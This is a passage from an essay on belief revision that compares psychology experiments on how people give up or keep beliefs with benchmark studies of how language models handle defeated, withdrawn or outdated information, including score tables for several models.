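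Clearer instructions helped only modestly on average, which suggests that misreading the request was not the models' only problem. Park and colleagues tried several kinds of instructions on five of the models. When they asked for an independent judgment that did not assume the answer should change, accuracy on candidates that should stay rose by 9.4 percentage points, but the average gain over all four tasks was only 1.8. Asking the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by 3.2 points on average, compared with 1.4 for a general request to be accurate.

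Training had a much larger effect. After fine-tuning on examples of a task, the same five models improved on that task by an average of 31.5 to 53.2 points in cases where the answer should stay the same. All five reached at least 98.8 percent on the candidate task. But training on that task carried over only weakly to the others. Accuracy rose by an average of 6.0 points on FOLIO, 5.8 on bAbI and 2.0 on ProofWriter, and Llama's accuracy on FOLIO fell by 10.8 points. The models may therefore have learned patterns specific to each task more than a general way of checking what support remains.

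All ten models were open-weight (anyone can download them) and had between about 4 billion and 32 billion parameters. Park and colleagues did not test the leading proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and they did not let any model reason at length before answering. Their results therefore do not indicate how often the most capable systems make this mistake.

### Which reasons are worth keeping?

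In these studies, people often kept a belief after it had lost its support, while the models often dropped a conclusion that was still supported. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison of people with models. The participants had formed impressions of themselves or explained a fire, and the models had applied explicit rules. People might do well on the candidate task, and models might keep using a withdrawn report about a fire.

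Both mistakes come from failing to work out what the remaining evidence supports. Someone makes the first by following positive undermining too loosely, and the second by treating the loss of one reason as the loss of all. A truth maintenance system avoids both in simple cases because it keeps a conclusion exactly when at least one valid justification remains. Park and colleagues suggest that a language model might do better with an external memory that makes such dependencies explicit. Their results also show that storing the evidence is not enough, since the models often failed to use scores they had been given.

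None of this refutes Harman's point that remembering reasons takes effort. People forget their reasons and make mistakes as a result, but neither fact shows whether remembering them all would be worth the effort. Whether a reason is worth remembering depends on how likely it is to fail and how much rests on it. Gärdenfors was probably right that any one justification seldom fails, but many beliefs can share a source. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that Mara will learn her timetable was wrong, and that a mistaken belief about a train would cost her $20. Remembering the source of one such belief is worth about 20 cents to her. If ten of her plans rest on the same timetable, remembering that one fact, without the page, is worth about $2.

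## What people and language models give up when beliefs conflict

Mara may remember that she based R ("the 9:00 runs") on C ("the timetable is current") and N ("there is no disruption"), but she still needs a way to choose which of the two to give up when the train fails to come. The theories of belief change offer several. They disagree when treated as predictions about behavior, so psychologists can compare them with what people do.

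Suppose someone believes "if p, then q" and also believes p, and then learns that q is false. They have to give up either the rule or the particular fact. Gärdenfors thought that a scientist should usually give up an observation before a law, which suggests that people will give up the fact. Elio and Pelletier (1997), in *Belief Change as Propositional Update*, contrast this with the opposite intuition, that we can be surest of direct observations and that rules only summarize them. On that view, people will give up the rule. Someone who changes as little as possible will give up only one of the two. The specificity principle, which predicts that people will keep the narrower rule, applies only when two rules conflict.

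Entrenchment theory predicts that people will give up whichever belief is less entrenched. This prediction cannot fail if we infer entrenchment from what people give up, so testing it requires measuring how firmly they hold each belief before the conflict.

### Rules and particular facts

In their first experiment, Elio and Pelletier gave 120 students problems of this kind, half of them in symbols and half in a science-fiction story. In one story, the students first learned that aliens called Pylons live in any ancient ruin that has a force field, and that no Pylons live in the tallest ruin, which therefore has no force field. Then they learned that it does have one. Across all the problems, only 22 percent of the choices kept the rule and reversed the fact, while 38 percent rejected the rule alone and 40 percent rejected the rule and left the fact uncertain.

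Two of the three options rejected the rule, so students choosing at random would have rejected it two thirds of the time. A later experiment avoided this problem by offering 35 students only two options. In one example, they read that a photography club admits non-students if it receives student fees and charges dues, and that it does both. They then read that the club's bylaws exclude non-students. The students rejected the rule in 82 percent of their choices.

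These results count against the prediction that people protect rules. However, the rule was about an imaginary photography club, and the students had no reason to trust it. Politzer and Carles (2001), in *Belief Revision and Uncertain Reasoning*, therefore varied how believable the rule was. One plausible rule was that Alex will change his car if it is beyond repair. The implausible version was that someone will change his car if his neighbor buys a new one. Nineteen judges rated the rules' plausibility in advance. When 36 other students faced contradictions, they revised the implausible rules 91 percent of the time and the plausible ones only 44 percent of the time. When the rule was plausible, they revised the fact instead in a small majority of cases.

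This is the kind of test entrenchment theory needs, and the result supports it. Politzer and Carles count the result against any account that derives entrenchment from logical form alone, because all the problems had the same form. They also doubt that people give up conditionals simply because they are conditionals. In another experiment, students were about as ready to revise "the city is not inhabited both by Klingons and Bagors", which contains no "if", as they were to revise a conditional. Politzer and Carles suggest that people doubt the more complex premise because more of it could be wrong.

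Mara's conditional, (C ∧ N) → R, is more complex than C or N but very plausible, because N rules out everything that could stop a train. A simpler rule, "if the timetable lists a train, it runs", would be easier to reject. People who reject that rule may be doing much the same as Mara does when she gives up N, since both allow for an exception.

### Doubting and rejecting

Elio and Pelletier's students often chose to leave something uncertain, although the options did not always allow it. Politzer and Carles let 80 business students call a premise false, call it "not sure", or write their own answer. The students expressed doubt 78 percent of the time and outright denial 17 percent. With the everyday rules about cars and similar matters, the proportions were nearly equal, at 52 and 48 percent, so the preference for doubt depends on the material.

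Politzer and Carles take this as support for the view that belief comes in degrees. But someone who says it is "not sure" that the city is inhabited by Klingons may have retracted that belief without coming to believe the opposite. AGM can represent this as contraction, without using degrees of belief.

An earlier experiment by Politzer and Christian George, described by Politzer and Carles, is better evidence for degrees of belief. People read that a camera starts if anybody touches an object on display, and that it did not start. About 80 percent concluded that nobody had touched an object, with equal numbers answering "probably true" and "certainly true". In a second group, who also read that the camera was properly plugged in, "certainly" was twice as common as "probably". In a third, who read that nothing was wrong with the equipment or the power supply, it was three times as common.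 The added information made people surer of the conclusion without changing how many accepted it.

### Where minimal change fails

The principle of minimal change describes some of these choices well. For example, only 15 to 20 percent of the business students in Politzer and Carles's study revised both premises. The principle describes choices less well when one belief depends on another.

Suppose Mara believes that if the timetable lists the 9:00, it runs, and that if it runs, she will be at the coast by noon. The timetable lists it, so she expects to be there by noon. She then learns that the 9:00 did not run. She has to give up either the first rule or her belief that the timetable lists the 9:00. She could still expect to arrive by noon, since nothing she has learned contradicts that, and she would then change fewer beliefs. But when Elio and Pelletier gave students problems with this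 structure, 81 percent of the choices left the final conclusion uncertain. Doyle's truth maintenance system would also have withdrawn the conclusion, because its only justification had failed. Elio and Pelletier suggest that people may care more about which beliefs depend on which than about how many they change.

Their last two experiments compared people's choices with four formal definitions of minimal change. For example, suppose Mara believes that either all four early trains ran or none did, then learns that the first ran but the third and fourth did not. Did the second run?

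Under Mukesh Dalal's definition, she should look for the new possibility closest to any of the old ones. If the second train did not run, she has to change only one thing in the old possibility that no train ran, but if it did run, she has to change at least two things in either old possibility. She should therefore conclude that it did not run. On a problem of this form, people tended to leave the question open. One of the other definitions also leaves it open, but across all the problems, Elio and Pelletier found that people followed none of the four definitions. People kept only what was definitely true, or definitely false, in both the old information and the new.

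That seems more sensible than Dalal's answer. Learning that the trains did not all share the same fate gives Mara no reason to think that as many as possible did. A definition that counts changes is justified only if small departures from her old beliefs are more likely than large ones, and she may not know whether they are.

### Withdrawing a valid inference

In these experiments, new information contradicted a conclusion, but people also withdraw conclusions that nothing has contradicted. In 1989 the psychologist Ruth Byrne told participants that if a woman has an essay to write, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to write. Of these participants, 96 percent concluded that she will study late in the library. Among others who also read that if the library stays open, she will study late in the library, only 38 percent drew the conclusion, although it still follows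 by ordinary deduction from the first two statements.

The effect depends on what the extra sentence suggests. When it gave having a textbook to read as another reason to study, 96 percent again drew the conclusion. The first rule depends on the library being open, which people had taken for granted, much as Mara takes N for granted. Mentioning the library's hours reminds them that this condition could fail. The reminder works like an undercutting defeater, because nobody has said that the library is closed.

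People also withdraw conclusions to different degrees. Politzer and Carles describe a study by Chan and Chua in which people reasoned from the rule that Steven will attend a party if he is invited. The more essential an extra condition seemed, the fewer people concluded from his invitation that he would attend, and the more answered "maybe or maybe not".

### Explaining a conflict before repairing it

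Philip Johnson-Laird and his colleagues think that revision is mostly a by-product of explanation. In one of their problems, people are told that if someone pulled the trigger, the gun fired, and that someone pulled the trigger. They are then told that the gun did not fire. People tend to suggest what might have happened, for example that somebody had unloaded the gun, rather than make the minimal repair of dropping one of the first two statements. That explanation makes the if-then statement false on this occasion, so anyone who accepts it has also revised their beliefs.

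In 2011 Sangeet Khemlani and Johnson-Laird reported three experiments in which participants judged explanations like this to be more probable than minimal denials of a premise. This is a serious problem for minimal change as a description of how people revise their beliefs, since an explanation adds a new belief when a denial would have been enough to resolve the conflict.

Judging the explanation more probable than the denial is also a mistake in probability whenever the explanation implies the denial. If somebody unloaded the gun, pulling the trigger did not fire it, so the unloading cannot be more probable than the failure to fire. The habit of explaining may still be useful. If Mara on the platform thinks of a fallen tree, she can look for news of one, whereas "either C or N is false" gives her nothing to look up.

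### Ranks or probabilities?

In *Behavioural And Theoretical Support for Ranking Theory as an Alternative Model*, Go and Anderson asked people to grade their disbelief on the scale used in Spohn's theory, from 0 for "not surprising" to infinity for "impossible". The questions in the first three experiments, with 431 participants, were about matters with no known probabilities, such as the weather in September or the future price of a house. Participants generally obeyed Spohn's rule against disbelieving both a statement and its negation.

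If a rank were only a probability on a logarithmic scale, a logarithmic formula should closely predict people's ranks from their probabilities. The formula explained about 4 percent of the variation in ranks in the first three experiments, and 55 percent in a fourth, in which 201 people learned frequencies by observation. Go and Anderson conclude that ranks measure something different from probability. Another explanation is that people use the rank scale differently, as Spohn's theory allows, so one person's 4 may correspond to another's 40. Pooling their answers could then hide a close fit between each person's ranks and probabilities.

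The fourth experiment also included a case with three equally probable outcomes. Ranks matched the true distribution for 58 percent of participants, compared with 34 percent for stated probabilities. But the rank task may have been easier, since anyone who found none of the outcomes surprising could write 0 three times.

A fifth experiment used an urn with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow balls in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both preferences. Of 290 participants, 31.4 percent showed this pattern in their bets and only 8.6 percent in their grades of surprise. Go and Anderson regard the grades as a purer measure of belief. That is possible, but the bettors may also have disliked unknown odds for reasons unrelated to their beliefs.

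So far, the experiments give stronger evidence that people can use ranks than that ranks describe their beliefs better than probabilities do. Participants graded their beliefs but did not have to resolve a conflict among them, so Spohn's laws of revision remain largely untested.

### Language models and exceptions

In 2024 Bryan Wilie and colleagues adapted Byrne's task for language models in a benchmark called Belief-R. They tested about thirty models and found that those good at revising a conclusion when necessary often revised it when they should have kept it. Park and colleagues later found, in experiments on withdrawn support, that models had similar difficulty keeping answers that should stay the same.

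*Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING* (Allaway and McKeown, 2025) tested whether models can tell if new information strengthens, weakens or does not affect a default conclusion. In one example, cats sleep in trees and a Wumox is a cat, so Wumoxes presumably sleep in trees. Learning that leopards sleep in trees should strengthen this conclusion, learning that cheetahs don't should weaken it, and learning that dogs don't should make no difference.

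The twelve models are now old, and include GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and three generations of Llama. The best overall score was about 0.64 out of 1, on a measure that gives the three kinds of answer equal weight. Llama 3 was right more than 99 percent of the time about supporting examples of the same kind, such as the leopards, but almost never about irrelevant information. GPT-4 correctly labeled nearly all the irrelevant information, but it also labeled most of the supporting examples as irrelevant.

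Most of the models seemed to follow the specificity principle, which says that a narrower rule outweighs a broader one. If a Wumox is a cheetah, and cheetahs do not sleep in trees, the conclusion that the Wumox sleeps in trees should become less likely. Eight of the twelve models gave the right answer at least 88 percent of the time. However, most models answered "less likely" more often when the new information contained the word "not", whether or not the information was relevant. Some of the correct answers may therefore have come from the wording and not from comparing the two rules.

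*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) uses generated conversations in which a model receives new facts one at a time and must answer after each whether a conclusion holds. Some facts introduce exceptions, and some are irrelevant. Others come from sources ranked by priority, and a claim from a higher-ranked source should override one from a lower-ranked source. All the names are invented words, so a model can't rely on what it learned in training about real things such as penguins.

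The test set has 900 conversations and 18,390 questions. Sadhu and colleagues ran nine models on it, one of them (Qwen3-32B) both with and without extended reasoning. They then looked at turns on which a model had just answered "yes", and compared its accuracy when the next fact supported the conclusion with its accuracy when the next fact defeated it. A large gap means that the model accepts support but resists correction:

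| Model | Gap on default rules (points) | Gap on inherited properties (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning | 1 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 60 | 32 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8 | 18 |
| Gemma 4 26B (mixture of experts) | −1 | 31 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55 | 36 |

When given a fact that defeated a default rule's conclusion, GPT-5.1 answered correctly only 3.5 percent of the time. A model can recognize that a fact weakens a conclusion and still fail to revise its answer. GPT-5 mini correctly classified 95 percent of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but it revised its answer correctly only 20 percent of the time. Extended reasoning nearly removed this gap for Qwen3-32B, but it does not seem to work for every model, since GPT-5 mini also reasons before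 it answers.

The gaps partly reflect the form of the test. When Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order of the two questions on each turn, the gap for the Gemma mixture-of-experts model on default rules rose from −1 to 26 points. The scoring also counts a defeated conclusion as false, so a model that answers "unknown" would lose the point, even though that answer is reasonable when a new fact only undercuts the conclusion.

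Models also differed in how well they ignored irrelevant facts. On branching hierarchies, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly changed its answer after 36 percent of the facts about unrelated branches, compared with less than 1 percent for GPT-5.1 and Gemma 4 31B. A model that seldom changes its answer will do well on this measure and badly on defeating facts, which may partly explain GPT-5.1's results.

### Memories that later events overtake

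Computer scientists distinguish *revision*, in which a reasoner learns more about an unchanged world, from *update*, in which the world has changed. The experiments on people tested revision. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested update in AI assistants that remember past conversations. For example, a user mentions cycling to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. The two remarks don't contradict each other, but an assistant that now recommends a cycle route has failed to infer that the user can't currently cycle.

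Chao and colleagues wrote 400 such scenarios and buried them in long chat histories. They asked each model three kinds of question. The first asks directly whether the old belief still holds. The second takes the old belief for granted, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bike the user "rides every day". The third only requires the model to act on the new situation, such as by planning this week's commute. In half the scenarios both remarks concern the same matter, such as where the user lives. In the other half, the change has to carry over from one matter to another, as with the leg and the commute. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the same-matter scenarios first in each pair:

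| System | Recognizes the change | Rejects the false premise | Acts on the change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| CUPMem, using GPT-4o mini | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

When asked, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually identified a memory as out of date, but it still accepted the premise of most questions that assumed the memory was current. All the models in the study date from March 2026 or earlier, so the scores do not show how well later models would do.

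Chao and colleagues built CUPMem, a memory system that checks which older memories new information might affect, including those on related matters. It marks each one as current, out of date, replaced or unknown. A truth maintenance system does something similar but relies on recorded justifications, whereas CUPMem has a language model judge what depends on what. Without CUPMem, GPT-4o mini scored only 8.7 percent. Most of the gain from adding it came from recognizing changes and rejecting false premises. CUPMem did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro at acting on a change.

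For some of the expected answers, the model must reject an earlier belief, not just doubt it. In one scenario, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, and the model is expected to infer that the user no longer lives there. But the user could also be on a long visit to Arizona, so an assistant that asked whether the user had moved would be reasoning well.

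A model can also confuse a conflict among facts with a conflict among people's beliefs. In 2025 Mirac Suzgun and colleagues published tests of 24 models on 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and fact. In one task, a user states a belief and asks whether they hold it. The correct answer is yes even if the belief is false. GPT-4o was right 98.2 percent of the time when the belief was true but only 64.4 percent when it was false, and DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90 percent to 14.4 percent. The models did better with the false beliefs of third parties. A model that makes this mistake denies that a person holds a belief when it should deny only the belief itself, since "Mara believes that the 9:00 runs" can be true even if the 9:00 doesn't run.

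### Should a logic follow human judgments?

These studies show how people and models reason, but theorists often disagree about the standard for reasoning well. Byrne described her participants as suppressing a valid inference, while in Belief-R the same behavior in models counts as correct revision. Sadhu and colleagues took their correct answers from a formal procedure based on one theory of inheritance and did not compare them with human answers, so a high score means agreement with that theory.

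*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests 28 models, and one of its problems is whether "Fs are G" and "a is not G" support the conclusion that a is not F. Poole's Theorist draws this conclusion unless someone adds a constraint, and Reiter's default logic does not, so marking a model's answer right or wrong requires choosing between the two systems' treatments of it.

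One argument for using human judgments is that logicians already do. They consider a logic defective if it cannot conclude that penguins have wings, because that conclusion seems obvious. In 2005 Pelletier and Elio argued that researchers invented default logics to reproduce reasoning that ordinary people do easily, so the logics should be judged against how people reason. If intuitions are the evidence, it is better to collect them from many people than from the few who designed the logic.

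Human judgments can also show that a theorist has misread the premises. Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen explain Byrne's results by supposing that people understand her rule as "if she has an essay to write and nothing unusual happens, she will study late in the library". On that reading, her participants made no mistake. A program that takes instructions from people needs to interpret their rules the same way.

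However, people make mistakes that no logic should copy, such as rating an explanation as more probable than something it implies. They also disagree on some questions, which leaves no common judgment for a logic to follow. When Allaway and McKeown had annotators answer 390 of their questions, the answers matched the official labels 79 percent of the time. But on two kinds of question, the annotators agreed with one another only about half the time or less. One kind concerned whether a fact about one sort of animal supports the same conclusion about another, such as whether koalas sleeping in trees makes it more likely that a kind of cat does.

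Some standards also do not depend on what people say. If someone's credences break the laws of probability, other credences would score better on the accuracy measure whatever the facts are, and whatever most people think. People's judgments about cases are therefore good evidence of what they mean by a rule and which exceptions they take for granted, but poor evidence of whether Mara should blame the timetable or the signals. If most commuters blamed the signals at a station where the timetable changes every week, a logic designed to match their judgments would repeat their mistake.
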